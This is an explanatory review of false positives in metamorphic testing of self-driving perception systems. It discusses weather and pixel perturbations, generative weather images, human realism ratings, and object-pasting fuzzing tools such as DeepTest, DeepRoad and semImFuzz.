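# False positives in simulation-free metamorphic testing of perception systems

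## Testing perception without a simulator, and what counts as a false positive

A perception system is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, including where the road runs, what objects are on it and how far away they are. Engineers often test this software by taking a real camera image or laser scan, altering it in a known way (such as adding fog or another car) and checking whether the output changes as it should. This is called metamorphic testing, and it is simulation-free when the inputs come from real recordings rather than a simulated world. The method needs few resources and produces very large numbers of tests. Some of these tests are false positives, meaning that they report a failure when the system is not at fault. For example, an altered photograph may show something that no camera could have recorded, and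 a system that misreads it may still work properly on the road.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, divide a typical driving system into four modules. Sensing collects the raw data, perception interprets them, planning chooses a path, and control steers and brakes. Planning has only the perception output to go on, so a pedestrian missing from that output is a pedestrian the car makes no plan to avoid. (Some designs merge perception, planning and control into one learned model that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands.)

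Perception covers several tasks. In semantic segmentation, or pixel labelling, the system assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and names its class. Many cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and records them as a three-dimensional cloud of points. A detector then places its boxes in that cloud. Tang and colleagues note that LiDAR copes better than a camera with shadow and bright sun, and many systems combine the two.

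### Why the answers are missing

Every test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether an output passes or fails. The rule is easy to write for a program that sorts numbers. For a photograph of a street, somebody has to look at the picture and write down the correct interpretation, called the ground truth. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Omran and colleagues, 2016) reports how long this took for a widely used collection of labelled street images. Annotating and checking one finely labelled image took more than an hour and a half on average, or over 7,500 hours for 5,000 images. The team labelled another 20,000 images in less than seven minutes each by accepting rough object boundaries. At the finer standard, 100,000 new test images would take at least 150,000 hours of human work.

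Software engineers call it the oracle problem when checking a program's result is impossible or impractical. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025) reviews the usual ways around it, most of which suit perception poorly. One is to look for program crashes, but a system can label a pedestrian as pavement without crashing. Another is to have a second team write an independent version of the program and compare outputs, but this is expensive for such a large system and doesn't show which version is wrong when the two disagree. Metamorphic testing requires less, because it checks only whether the outputs for two related inputs relate to each other as they should.

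### Four sources of tests

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, compare four places a perception test can come from.

The obvious alternative to a simulator is to test on the road. A team drives, records and annotates the data, so the inputs are real. But annotation is slow, and it is unsafe to repeatedly stage dangerous events, such as a car swerving in front of the test vehicle. Woodlief and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate their reliability, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years.

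A simulator removes both difficulties. It records every object in its world, so the ground truth is already known, and it can generate an almost unlimited range of scenes. But a failure in simulation may have no counterpart on a real street.

Low-level changes alter the pixels of a real recording without regard to what they depict. Examples include mirroring the image, adding noise, covering part of it with a box, and laying fog over the whole. These changes are fast, and the original answer usually carries over to the new image. However, they lack novelty, meaning distance from the data already available. A follow-up image with added fog still shows the same street and the same cars. Some changes also make the correct label for a region unclear, as when a box covers half a person.

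The remaining option is to change what the scene contains. A tester takes a car from one photograph, pastes it onto the road in another, and labels the pixels it covers as "car" in the ground truth. This produces much more novel tests, but it also creates many more ways to end up with an impossible picture, because perspective, light, shadow and overlap must all be correct. Woodlief and colleagues, who built a tool of this kind, guard against bad edits with preconditions, such as allowing a car only where there is a road, and acknowledge that every such rule shrinks the set of tests they can make.

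Both kinds of alteration fall between road testing and simulation in realism, because they start from real recordings but lose some realism with each edit.

### Metamorphic relations

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) asked whether tests that a program had already passed, which testers normally set aside, could still help find errors. In one of their examples, a program that computes the shortest path through a network returns a distance of 34 between two nodes. That number is hard to check in a large network. But if the links have no direction, the distance from the end back to the start must also be 34, so running the faulty program again with the two nodes swapped exposes its error.

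*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives the modern definition. Let f be the function that a program is supposed to compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a relation R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, that necessarily holds between inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their correct outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The tester runs the actual program P on these inputs and checks whether R still holds with P's outputs in place of f's. If it does not, P is faulty. The original input is called the source test, and the input made from it is called the follow-up test.

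Most relations in use have a simpler shape, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write as an implication: if the inputs stand in a certain relation, then the outputs must stand in a certain relation. Two examples from driving, with f as the correct labelling of an image:

- If x₂ is the scene x₁ with fog added, then f(x₂) = f(x₁). Fog does not turn a car into a tree, so the labels stay as they were.
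- If x₂ is the scene x₁ with a car added in region r, then f(x₂) is "car" inside r and equals f(x₁) everywhere else.

Under the fog relation, the output should stay the same, while under the car relation it should change in a known way. Both are metamorphic relations, because the definition doesn't require the two outputs to be equal.

A tester can check such a relation in two ways. The first is to compare the system's output on the altered image with its output on the original. This needs no annotation, but it misses any error that occurs in both. For example, a system that mistakes a lorry for a building both in clear weather and in fog satisfies the relation. Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens in language models, where labelled answers were available for comparison. In about 27% of their tests, the relation held although the answer to the source input was wrong. The second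 way is to compare the output with ground truth that the tester has altered to match the image, as Woodlief and colleagues do. This catches the lorry error, but it works only for recordings that somebody has already annotated.

In ordinary software, a violated relation is near-conclusive evidence of a fault. Chen and colleagues describe how testing with one simple relation revealed more than 100 faults in two popular C compilers. Cho and colleagues explain why violations are such strong evidence with an even simpler relation, x² = (−x)². Negating a number is an exact operation, so a squaring program that breaks this relation is wrong. Adding fog to a photograph is not exact. The relation is about fog, but the system receives an image whose pixels software has paled to resemble fog. The relation's premise may therefore be false, in which case a violation does not prove a fault.

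### Conformity

The altered image needs to be one that a real sensor could have acquired from some configuration of the real world. Woodlief and colleagues say that such a sensor reading conforms. A failing test whose input does not conform is likely to be a false positive, since the failure would not occur on a real road.

The word "some" matters because a conforming scene may be rare or may never have happened. A lorry lying on its roof across three lanes conforms, but an ordinary car with no shadow at noon does not if everything else on the street casts one. Other cases are borderline. When Woodlief and colleagues recoloured a red car blue, its brake lights turned blue as well. Such a car could physically exist, but traffic regulations make it implausible, and whether it should count depends partly on what the test is for.

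Conformity also differs from looking real. A person can overlook a shadow that falls the wrong way, and a genuine photograph taken in strange light can look fake. Most studies nevertheless have to use human judgement, and people do not agree especially well. In *AutoMT* (2025), a study of automatically generated driving tests, users rated 118 follow-up tests for consistency and put 64.5% of them above neutral. Their agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Users complained that some low-rated scenes were blurry and unnaturally smooth.

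Since an input either conforms or does not, and a test either passes or reports a failure, four combinations are possible.

| | The test passes | The test reports a failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Conforming input** | Modest evidence that the system handles this kind of scene | A real fault, provided the expected answer and the oracle are sound |
| **Nonconforming input** | No evidence about real scenes, though the test still swells the count of passes | Probably a false positive; no evidence about real scenes until someone repairs the input |

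Testers tend to worry about the lower right cell, because that is where they waste time. The lower left cell is easier to forget because nobody looks into a test that passed. Impossible images that the system happened to read as expected therefore stay in the total and make the testing look more thorough than it was.

A result in the lower right cell also doesn't show that the model is correct. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example from outside driving in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*. They tested learned models that stand in for computationally intensive physics simulations, in this case of fluid flowing past a cylinder. They scored each result separately on how badly it broke the relation and how far the input lay outside the relation's valid range. One relation requires that mirroring the scene should mirror the predicted flow. The model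 broke it on all ten recorded frames, but the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off centre, so the mirrored scene did not match the original grid and the relation did not strictly apply. The failures might have come from the model or from the geometry. Li and colleagues then built a symmetric grid, on which the relation does apply, and found failures in all 18 runs across six trained versions of the model. This showed that the model was at fault, which the invalid test could not have done. A perception tester can do much the same by correcting the shadow or the perspective in a suspect image and running the system again.

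### Three causes of a false positive

An impossible input is the cause that gets most attention, but a test can also go wrong when the image is perfectly possible.

The expected answer may be wrong. Suppose the fog is realistic but so thick that a distant cyclist has vanished from the image. Under the invariant relation, the expected label is still "cyclist", but it is reasonable for the system not to report one. This is a failure of label preservation, the requirement that the expected answer remain correct after the alteration. Cho and colleagues found the same problem with text. One of their relations requires the same answer after a word is misspelled, and it changed "capital of Chile" to "apitpul of Chile", which made the right answer unclear. The expected answer can also be wrong because the tester misunderstands the system. Zhang tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, with relations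 that only seemed likely to hold, and found an apparent defect that turned out to be such a misunderstanding.

A false positive can also arise because the oracle is too strict. No pixel labeller reproduces the annotators' outlines exactly, so if the oracle required exact equality, almost every test would fail. In practice, testers report a failure only when the difference exceeds a tolerance. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) does this for a robot's vision software by sorting deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counting only moderate and large ones as violations. Experts in the application set the limits, which are stricter where safety is at stake.

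That is sensible but rather loose. Li and colleagues offer a firmer principle, that the tolerance must be larger than the error the measurement would produce on a correct output. When they checked one physical law, the measurement showed a clear violation even on the reference data, so they did not use that relation as a pass-or-fail test. A perception tester could measure how far two careful annotators differ on the same image and allow the system at least that much difference. But the tolerance can also be too large. A pedestrian far down the road covers very few pixels, so a generous tolerance will let the system miss the pedestrian entirely.

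It is hard to say how often each cause occurs in perception tests, because studies tend to inspect failures for conformity and not count the other two causes. The best breakdown comes from tests of language models, where Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 reported violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. Among the rest, the most common problem was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. The next most common was faulty comparison of outputs, for instance when the oracle did not match two differently worded answers that both meant "unknown". Only one violation came from a relation that made no sense for its input. The same causes apply to images, though the proportions may differ.

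The right repair for a false positive depends on its cause. An impossible image calls for a better edit or a validator, a program that rejects unsuitable inputs before they are run. A wrong expectation calls for a corrected label, and an overly strict oracle needs a wider tolerance. Rerunning the test fixes none of these problems. When Cho and colleagues ran each failing test ten times in total, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false positives failed every time.

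### Two ways to count

Many papers report a "false positive rate" for their tests, but usually not in the sense used in statistics textbooks. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 altered images and 100 of the tests report a failure. Of those 100 images, 40 turn out to be nonconforming, and we assume the other 60 reveal real faults. The false-positive share, the fraction of reported failures that are false, is then 40%. The same 40 images make up 0.4% of all the tests.

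The textbook rate is close to the smaller number. It divides the false alarms by all the tests in which the system was not at fault. If every pass was correct, that is 40 out of 9,940, again about 0.4%. Woodlief and colleagues give their results table the heading "False Positive Rate", but its figures are shares of reported failures. If the numbers are anything like those above, a reader who takes these figures for the textbook rate will think the method is about a hundred times worse than it is.

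Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The share is the proportion of reported failures that an engineer would waste time investigating. It depends heavily on the system under test. Suppose a better system, tested on the same 10,000 images, has only 10 real faults but still fails on the same 40 impossible images. The share rises to 80%, although the images haven't changed. On a poor system with 360 real faults, it falls to 10%. A better system might also fail on fewer of the impossible images, which would reduce the effect. Because a high share can result from either careless image editing or a strong system, comparing shares between studies that tested different systems is risky.

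The overall failure rate matters just as much. In the language-model experiments of Cho and colleagues, 38% of the inspected violations were false, nearly the same share as in the invented example. But about 18% of all their tests produced a violation, so there were roughly seven false alarms per hundred tests, compared with 0.4 in the example. The figure is rough because they inspected equal numbers of violations from each combination of model, task and relation, rather than in proportion to how often each one failed.

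Neither number measures how many of the 10,000 images were impossible. The tester found 40 impossible images by inspecting the 100 failures. The 9,900 passes might contain none or 4,000, and the only way to find out is to inspect a sample of them too.

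## Weather and pixel changes to driving images: DeepTest and DeepRoad

A car should follow a bend at much the same steering angle in fog as in sunshine, so when a tester blurs or brightens a driving photograph, or adds fog to it, the predicted angle should change little. It has proved hard to decide how similar the two angles must be, and even harder to add fog that looks real.

### The steering rule in DeepTest

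Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) presented *DeepTest*, to their knowledge the first systematic and automated tool for testing cars driven by neural networks. They tested three models, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had finished second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. Each model predicts a steering angle directly from camera images, so a test has only one number to check.

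DeepTest changes images in nine ways. It adds a constant to every pixel to change brightness, or multiplies every pixel by a constant to change contrast. It can also shift, scale, shear, rotate or blur the image, and it creates fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters. A search then applies several changes to the same image and keeps the combinations that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left inactive.

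The basic metamorphic relation is that the steering angle stays the same. Taken literally, it would flag a great deal of acceptable driving, because a car can often keep safely to its lane at either 4° or 5°. Tian and colleagues therefore relaxed it. Let θ̂ᵢ be the human label for image i, θₜᵢ the model's angle on the altered image, and MSE the model's mean squared error on the unaltered images (the average squared difference between its angles and the human ones). The altered image passes if

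(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE

where the tester chooses λ. The rule compares the model with the human label, not with its own earlier output, so it needs annotated recordings.

An example shows what λ does. The angles run from −25° to 25°, and Tian and colleagues divide them by 25. Chauffeur's mean squared error is 0.06, which we take to be on that scale. With λ = 1, the largest deviation allowed is 25 × √0.06, or about 6.1°. Suppose Chauffeur steers 7° away from the human label on one altered image, on a wide, empty road where this does no harm, and 12° away on another, beside a kerb where this is dangerous. The squared deviations, on the same scale, are 0.078 and 0.230. The last two columns of the table give the actual numbers of reports from the experiments, for all three models together.

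| λ | Deviation allowed for Chauffeur | Harmless 7° | Dangerous 12° | Rain reports | Fog reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1° | False positive | Reported | 6,133 | 9,018 |
| 2 | 8.7° | Passes | Reported | 2,650 | 6,503 |
| 5 | 13.7° | Passes | Missed | 741 | 4,448 |
| 10 | 19.4° | Passes | Missed | 63 | 2,801 |

Setting λ to 2 classifies both images correctly, but only because the harmless deviation happens to be the smaller one. If the 12° deviation were on the empty road and the 7° one beside the kerb, no value of λ would do so. Safe steering depends on the road, which the rule does not take into account.

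It also allows less accurate models larger deviations. At λ = 5, Rambo (with an error of 0.05) may deviate by up to 12.5°, and Epoch (with an error of 0.10) by up to 17.7°.

For some changes, even the label is in doubt. If the tool rotates a picture by 30°, nobody can say what the correct steering is without looking at the rotated picture. Tian and colleagues added a filter that counts reports from a simple change, at a given strength, only if the model's mean squared error under that change stays within a margin ε of its error on the originals. This removes extreme rotations, but it would also remove a brightness setting at which the model failed on most images, which a tester would want to know about. Tian and colleagues did not apply the filter to fog, rain or stacked changes.

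With λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, the tool reported 6,339 failures. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and agreed that 130 (about 2%) were false positives.

| Change | Reported failures | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes | 330 | 27 | 8.2% |
| Stacked changes | 820 | 46 | 5.6% |
| Rain | 741 | 23 | 3.1% |
| Fog | 4,448 | 34 | 0.8% |

Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 of the reports, nearly two thirds, and only 28 of those were judged false. Without those 4,112 reports, the share judged false rises to 4.6%.

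More importantly, Tian and colleagues called a report false when the model's steering was in fact safe. They did not check whether the picture could have come from a real camera, and they concede that their rain and fog may not be exactly reproducible in reality. If Rambo swerves because of fog that could not exist, that is probably a false positive too, but it isn't among the 130, so the 2% is best read as a lower bound.

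### Weather from a generative network

In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) thought DeepTest's weather images were so unrealistic that it was hard to tell whether a failure came from the driving model or the test. The fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke. The rain was a set of lines drawn over a sharp picture, whereas real rain wets the windscreen and blurs the view.

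Their alternative was a generative adversarial network, in which one part makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The method has four steps:

1. Collect sunny motorway frames from the Udacity data, and 1,000 frames each from YouTube videos of heavy snow and hard rain. Remove by hand the rainy frames that show windscreen wipers.
2. Train the network on sunny frames and, say, snowy ones. Two encoders compress both kinds into a shared code, which should hold the content of the scene without its weather. Two generators turn the code back into a sunny or a snowy picture. No sunny frame has a snowy twin, so the training also requires that a frame turned snowy and then sunny again should match the original.
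3. Encode each sunny test frame and decode it with the snowy generator.
4. Run the driving model on both frames and report an inconsistency if the two steering angles differ by more than a fixed bound.

This needs no human labels. Zhang and colleagues tried bounds from 10° to 40° on three Udacity models. In snow, reports for Chauffeur fell from 4,839 at the tightest bound to 653 at the loosest, and those for Rwightman fell from 334 to 14. Reports for the third model, Autumn, fell only from 11,635 to 10,239. In rain, Autumn had 5,279 reports at every bound, so its steering changed by more than 40° on each of those frames.

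Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn is unstable because it lacks a network with memory to make use of earlier frames. Another possible explanation is that Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion between frames, and steers by that. The generator repaints each frame separately, so the added snow or rain may jump about in a way that looks like motion. Rambo, which produced nearly all of DeepTest's fog reports, also works from differences between consecutive frames. Each image might then look plausible on its own even though no camera could have recorded the sequence. This is a guess, but a tester could check it by keeping the added weather steady from frame to frame.

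Zhang and colleagues offered example pictures as evidence of realism but gave no count of false positives. They also warned that the generator is hard to control and may leave out trees or cars. If a parked car disappears from the snowy version, the correct steering may change too, which would make the expected answer wrong even if the snow looks real.

The version of the paper published that September added a check on inputs. Zhang and colleagues intended it for use on the road, where a car could hand control to the driver instead of steering from unfamiliar images. The check passes each image through VGGNet, a widely used image-recognition network, and extracts one set of features that describes content and another that describes texture through the correlations between features. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, compresses these to three numbers per image. The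 check then measures the distance from the new image to each of a sample of training images, averages the 100 smallest distances, and rejects the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tried this check on samples of 600 images, using sunny images as training data. At a threshold of 2.5, it rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones, although all were real photographs. The check therefore measures how closely an image resembles the training data rather than whether it is realistic. That may be the right measure for a moving car, but a check used to validate tests would reject real rain and could accept an impossible image that resembles the training data.

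### Asking drivers whether the images look real

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving*, had people rate the pictures. Their tool, RMT, takes a rule written in ordinary English, such as "if a pedestrian appears on the roadside, the car should slow down". It parses the rule, edits the photographs and checks the model's predicted speed or steering. The edits included adding pedestrians and signs, removing lane lines, replacing buildings with trees and turning day into night. The later *AutoMT* uses language models to extract metamorphic relations from traffic rules.

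For the human study, Deng and colleagues sampled 345 pairs of original and edited images and divided them into 15 batches. They wanted eight workers from the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate each batch, and 64 people took part, some of whom did several batches. Workers were paid $0.50 for about 15 minutes' work. They rated how real the edited image looked and how reasonable the driving model's prediction was on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which predictions had violated a rule. Deng and colleagues excluded anyone with less than a year's driving experience from the analysis.

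Most of the edits scored well for realism. Added pedestrians and signs averaged about 6, night scenes and removed lane lines scored above 5, and buildings replaced with trees scored about 4.7. Agreement between raters averaged 0.48 (1 would be perfect). These ratings are decent evidence that the images look real to drivers, but not that they conform.

The second question bears more directly on false positives, and its results raise doubts about the method. For most rules, the median rating of the flagged predictions was 6, meaning that drivers found them reasonable. Only the tree and night rules scored lower, with averages of 4 and 5. Deng and colleagues still conclude that the violations were probably real errors, noting that the sample contained few violations for the other rules (5.4% of the images with added pedestrians, for example). The small number of violations is a good reason not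 to conclude much from those ratings, but the ratings still don't support their conclusion. Raters also agreed less on this question, at 0.37.

Deng and colleagues also compared three kinds of rain on the same 942 photographs: rain drawn by simple image-processing code as in DeepTest, rain from DeepRoad's network, and rain from a newer network. Under the rule that steering should stay the same, a VGG16-based model failed on 501, 541 and 546 images respectively, Epoch on 2, 11 and 20, and a third model on 0, 1 and 2. So the simple rain did not inflate the number of failures here, and the number depended far more on the model than on the kind of rain. Deng and colleagues treat the higher counts as a sign of better testing, but unless someone inspects the extra failures, they could equally be false positives.

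Counts from different tools are even harder to compare. Deng and colleagues took DeepRoad's bounds to be steering-wheel angles and converted 10° to 1.39° on the ±25° scale. By that conversion, DeepRoad's loosest bound of 40° is about 5.6°, which is stricter than DeepTest's rule for Chauffeur at λ = 1.

### Haze that thickens with distance

The published version of DeepRoad makes a further objection to DeepTest's fog, which is that real fog hides distant things more than near ones. The simplest artificial haze ignores this. It blends the same amount of a pale colour A into every pixel:

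new pixel = (1 − α) · old pixel + α · A

*DeepCert* (2021), a method for checking image classifiers, uses this kind of uniform haze as a simplification and notes that realistic haze needs complex models. *RawVLA* (2026) still uses the same simplification, setting α to 0.95 for every pixel to test a robot arm's vision. This probably matters less on a tabletop than on a road, because everything on a tabletop is at a similar distance.

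In the standard physical model, the share of the original light that gets through falls with distance d as t = e^(−βd), where β describes how thick the haze is. The new pixel is t · old pixel + (1 − t) · A. If β is 0.02 per metre, an object keeps 82% of its contrast with its background at 10 metres, 37% at 50 metres and 5% at 150 metres. Uniform haze with α = 0.5 leaves 50% at every distance.

The uniform version therefore fades the car directly ahead far more than real haze would, while leaving distant buildings visible. A system that misses the car may be failing on an impossible image. The uniform version also leaves the distant pedestrian much too clear, so a system that detects the pedestrian has passed an easier test than it would face in real haze.

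Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several person detectors on more realistic haze and defocus. They simulated both using distances obtained from stereo images, which are taken by two cameras side by side. *DehazeNet* (2016), a system for removing haze from photographs, had already used stereo pairs to make hazy test images. A tester who knows the distances can also calculate which people the haze has almost completely hidden and stop requiring the detector to find them.

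Pezzementi and colleagues found that both the ordinary and the distance-based changes sometimes made performance collapse, even when the change was barely perceptible. Such failures are hard to dismiss as false positives, since the person in the picture is still plainly visible. The team could also sometimes predict how well a detector would withstand the distance-based changes without the distance data. Simple changes may therefore be useful for a first comparison of detectors, even when the individual images aren't physically accurate.

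### A benchmark of 32 image changes

In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) set out to collect and compare all such changes. Their search returned 2,943 papers. They worked down a ranked list until ten studies in a row added nothing new, and found 38 kinds of change from 20 sources.

They then removed six. They dropped rotation, shearing and reflection because these can distort a scene so much that even a human couldn't tell how to steer. Rotation and shearing were both among DeepTest's nine changes. They also dropped two methods based on older, non-diffusion generative models, one because it works only on images like those it was trained on, and the other because it produced unrealistic textures and colours. The sixth, zoom blur, was too slow, taking 95.6 milliseconds per frame against a limit of 33.3.

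Lambertenghi and colleagues set the maximum strength of each remaining change by increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene, then going back one step. This limit, based on their own eyesight, protects the expected answer but does not make the images conform. The 32 changes include swapped colour channels, black zigzag lines and scrambled image frequencies, none of which a working camera would normally produce. Lambertenghi and colleagues acknowledge that many of the changes are not natural.

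They tested two systems, both on computer-generated scenes, so the results are evidence about the image changes, not about simulation-free testing as a whole. The first was SegFormer, which labels each pixel in an image. They scored it by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, so a perfect score is 1. It scored 0.66 on unaltered images. On average across five strengths, impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) lowered the score to 0.41 and fog lowered it to 0.56, while brightness changes made no difference. The fog filter at its strongest lowered the score to 0.29. Fog rendered by the simulator itself gave 0.37, so the filter covered a realistic range of difficulty, but the two kinds of fog may have caused different mistakes.

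The second system was a lane-keeping model, trained and tested separately in two simulators. With unaltered images, it completed every road in both. With artificial snow, it completed 30% of the runs in one simulator and 96% in the other. With false colours, it completed 24% and 82%. Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the gap between simulators mainly to how each one models the car's movement. If so, the number of failures under an image change depends heavily on the rest of the test set-up. They do not report what share of the failures were false positives, and it is unclear how many would matter on a real road.

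The altered images were more clearly useful for training. After further training on them, SegFormer's score rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in simulated fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in simulated rain. Some of this gain may come from the additional street scenes in the new training data, since the score on clear images also rose, from 0.66 to 0.72. The lane-keeping model went from completing 14% of foggy roads to 57%, although its steering became less smooth in most conditions. Tian and colleagues had found a similar gain years earlier, when retraining cut Epoch's error in fog from 0.18 to 0.10, but they tested on the same artificial fog they had trained with. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested on weather the simulator had rendered separately, which is better evidence that training on unrealistic images can help a system perform in more realistic conditions.

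## Cars and people added to real photographs: semantic image fuzzing

To make a street scene busier or more awkward, a tester has to change what the photograph contains, such as the number of cars, and the expected answer has to change with it. Weather and pixel changes cannot do this. Woodlief and colleagues call changing the content semantic fuzzing. Fuzzing is an established way of testing software by running a program on very large numbers of randomly altered inputs.

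Woodlief and colleagues named the general approach semSensFuzz and their program for camera images semImFuzz. The program can add a car or a person, or change a car's colour. They used it to make 150,000 test images, ran five leading pixel labellers on all of them, and checked by eye how many of the reported failures were false positives.

### Changing the picture and the labels together

Each source test is a pair (s, g), where s is a photograph and g is its ground truth, in this case a class label for every pixel. A semantic change edits both:

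(s′, g′) = (edit(s), relabel(g))

The system P passes if P(s′) = g′ or, in practice, if the two differ by less than a small tolerance.

The program uses the labels to decide how to edit a photograph. To add a car, it looks for a photograph whose ground truth contains a road, pastes in a car that annotators have already outlined elsewhere, and updates the labels to match. The new expected answer needs no further human work because it is built from existing annotations.

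The program can only add things the annotators labelled. Woodlief and colleagues eventually want to test rare and dangerous scenes, such as crashed or overturned vehicles. But Cityscapes, the collection of street photographs they used, has no label for a crashed car, so semImFuzz cannot search for one to add.

Recolouring is simpler, because a blue car has the same label as a red one. The program shifts the hue of all the car's pixels, which barely changes very dark ones, so the windows stay dark. A hue shift alone would also leave white cars white, so the program first darkens a pale car's bright pixels and makes their colour stronger.

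Woodlief and colleagues started with 3,475 annotated photographs from Cityscapes. They removed 42 on which the best of the five systems scored below 95%, leaving 3,433, because a failure on an already difficult photograph would be weak evidence that the change caused it.

### Checks on the added object

semImFuzz pastes an object at exactly the same pixel coordinates it had in its own photograph. If the cameras are alike and the object fills the same part of the frame, it should also be in the same position relative to the camera. The program leaves out objects that are partly hidden and those that are very small (less than 100 pixels on the longest side for vehicles, or 50 for people). It then makes three checks, and tries another object if any of them fails:

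1. **Perspective.** The vanishing point is where parallel lines, such as the two edges of a straight road, seem to meet. The program estimates it from the straight lines in each photograph. The two vanishing points must lie in the same quarter of the frame.
2. **Position.** The lower left corner of the box around the object must be on the road.
3. **Brightness.** The median brightness of the object must be within 5 units (about 2% of the scale) of the median brightness of the pixels it will cover.

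The perspective check is loose enough to accept a pasted car that is the wrong size for its position. Suppose the camera sits 1.2 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A point on the road d metres ahead then appears 2,400/d pixels below the horizon, so a car 20 metres away meets the road 120 pixels below it. If the car is pasted at the same height in a photograph whose horizon is 60 pixels higher in the frame, perhaps because the camera car was braking, it meets the road 180 pixels below the horizon. It then seems to stand 13.3 metres away but has the size of a car at 20 metres, so it is a third too small. The check can still pass, because both vanishing points can easily be in the same quarter of the frame. The check can also reject two photographs that match almost perfectly, because a forward-facing camera tends to put the vanishing point near the middle of the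 frame, where the quarters meet.

The brightness check has a different weakness because it compares the object with its background rather than with the light in the scene. It rejects white cars on dark tarmac, which are common, and can accept a dark car lit from the wrong side. The check also favours cars that are about as bright as their background. These may be harder to detect than most cars, so using them could help reveal faults, but it makes the tests less typical of real traffic.

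### How impossible images get through

Woodlief and colleagues published examples of bad images that passed their checks. In one, a car is much too small for its surroundings, as in the calculation above. In another, the program has pasted a car on top of a person walking a dog. Rejecting every image in which the new object covers an old one would prevent this, but it would also rule out many of the most useful tests, because parked cars often hide pedestrians. The program would need the distance to each object. Distances from stereo images, which Pezzementi and colleagues used to make haze, would settle many of these cases.

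A third example shows a car with a bright reflection on a cloudy street. The median misses this because a small highlight hardly affects the middle value. Woodlief and colleagues also show faults caused by recolouring, including the red car whose brake lights turned blue with the paint and a car with strong glare that came out covered in blotches.

Missing shadows are the most awkward problem because they affect every added object. The annotators' outline includes the car but not its shadow, and semImFuzz does not draw a new one because that would require information about the direction of the light and the positions of objects in the scene. Even under an overcast sky, a car darkens the road beneath it, so a strict reading of the definition of a conforming input would exclude nearly every daylight image with an added car. Woodlief and colleagues still accepted most of the images that caused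 moderate failures, so they must have overlooked or tolerated many missing shadows. Stricter reviewers could have reported much higher false-positive shares for the same images.

### Measuring the drop in accuracy

The score is the percentage of pixels that the system labels correctly. Woodlief and colleagues compare the score before the change with the score after it:

drop = score(P(s), g) − score(P(s′), g′)

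They ignore drops below 1 percentage point, because most changes cause a few errors around the edges of objects. A drop between 1 and 5 points is moderate, one between 5 and 10 is significant, and anything larger is extreme. For scale, the bonnet of the camera car, visible at the bottom of every Cityscapes photograph, takes up about 4.3% of the image.

As a side effect, the 1-point limit could let a system pass even if it completely misses a person or car that appears small in the photograph, which matters for safety. A Cityscapes photograph has about 2.1 million pixels, so one percentage point is about 21,000 pixels. A person 50 pixels tall covers at most 2,500 pixels, or about 0.1 points, and a car of the minimum size covers at most 10,000 pixels.

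As a result, in many of the reported failures the system has probably mislabelled something large behind the added object. Woodlief and colleagues show three examples in detail, all of this kind and all from a system called EfficientPS. An added person stands in front of a bus, and the system labels the bus a train (a drop of 1.37 points). An added car hides part of a train, and the system recognises only some of the rest (5.25 points). Another car hides part of a lorry, and the system labels much of the lorry as building (23.3 points). The score counts only area, although calling a bus a train is probably less dangerous than missing a pedestrian.

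If the added person covers the part of the bus that distinguishes it from a train, requiring the answer "bus" may be unfair even if the scene is possible. Woodlief and colleagues judged whether images conformed, so their false-positive figures probably leave out such failures.

Subtracting the scores also hides errors that the system makes both before and after the change, because they lower both scores and cancel out. Woodlief and colleagues chose the difference to compare systems with different levels of accuracy. They suggest that a fixed minimum score might work better for testing a single system.

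### Results of 150,000 tests

The five systems were among the strongest with publicly available code on the Cityscapes benchmark. Together they produced 1,210 reported failures from 884 altered images, because some images caused more than one system to fail.

| Change | Images | Runs on five systems | Reported failures | Failures per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car added | 50,000 | 250,000 | 877 | 35 |
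| Person added | 50,000 | 250,000 | 280 | 11 |
| Car recoloured | 50,000 | 250,000 | 53 | 2 |
| All changes | 150,000 | 750,000 | 1,210 | 16 |

Every system had more than 100 failures and at least one significant drop. Three of them had extreme drops, 20 in total.

Recolouring a car alters as many pixels as adding that car to another photograph, yet it rarely causes a failure. Woodlief and colleagues therefore argue that changing the content of a scene matters more than changing a large area. That is plausible, since a recoloured car hides nothing new. But it also keeps its own shadow, correct size and natural edges, so the figures would look much the same if many of the failures with added cars came from crude pasting.

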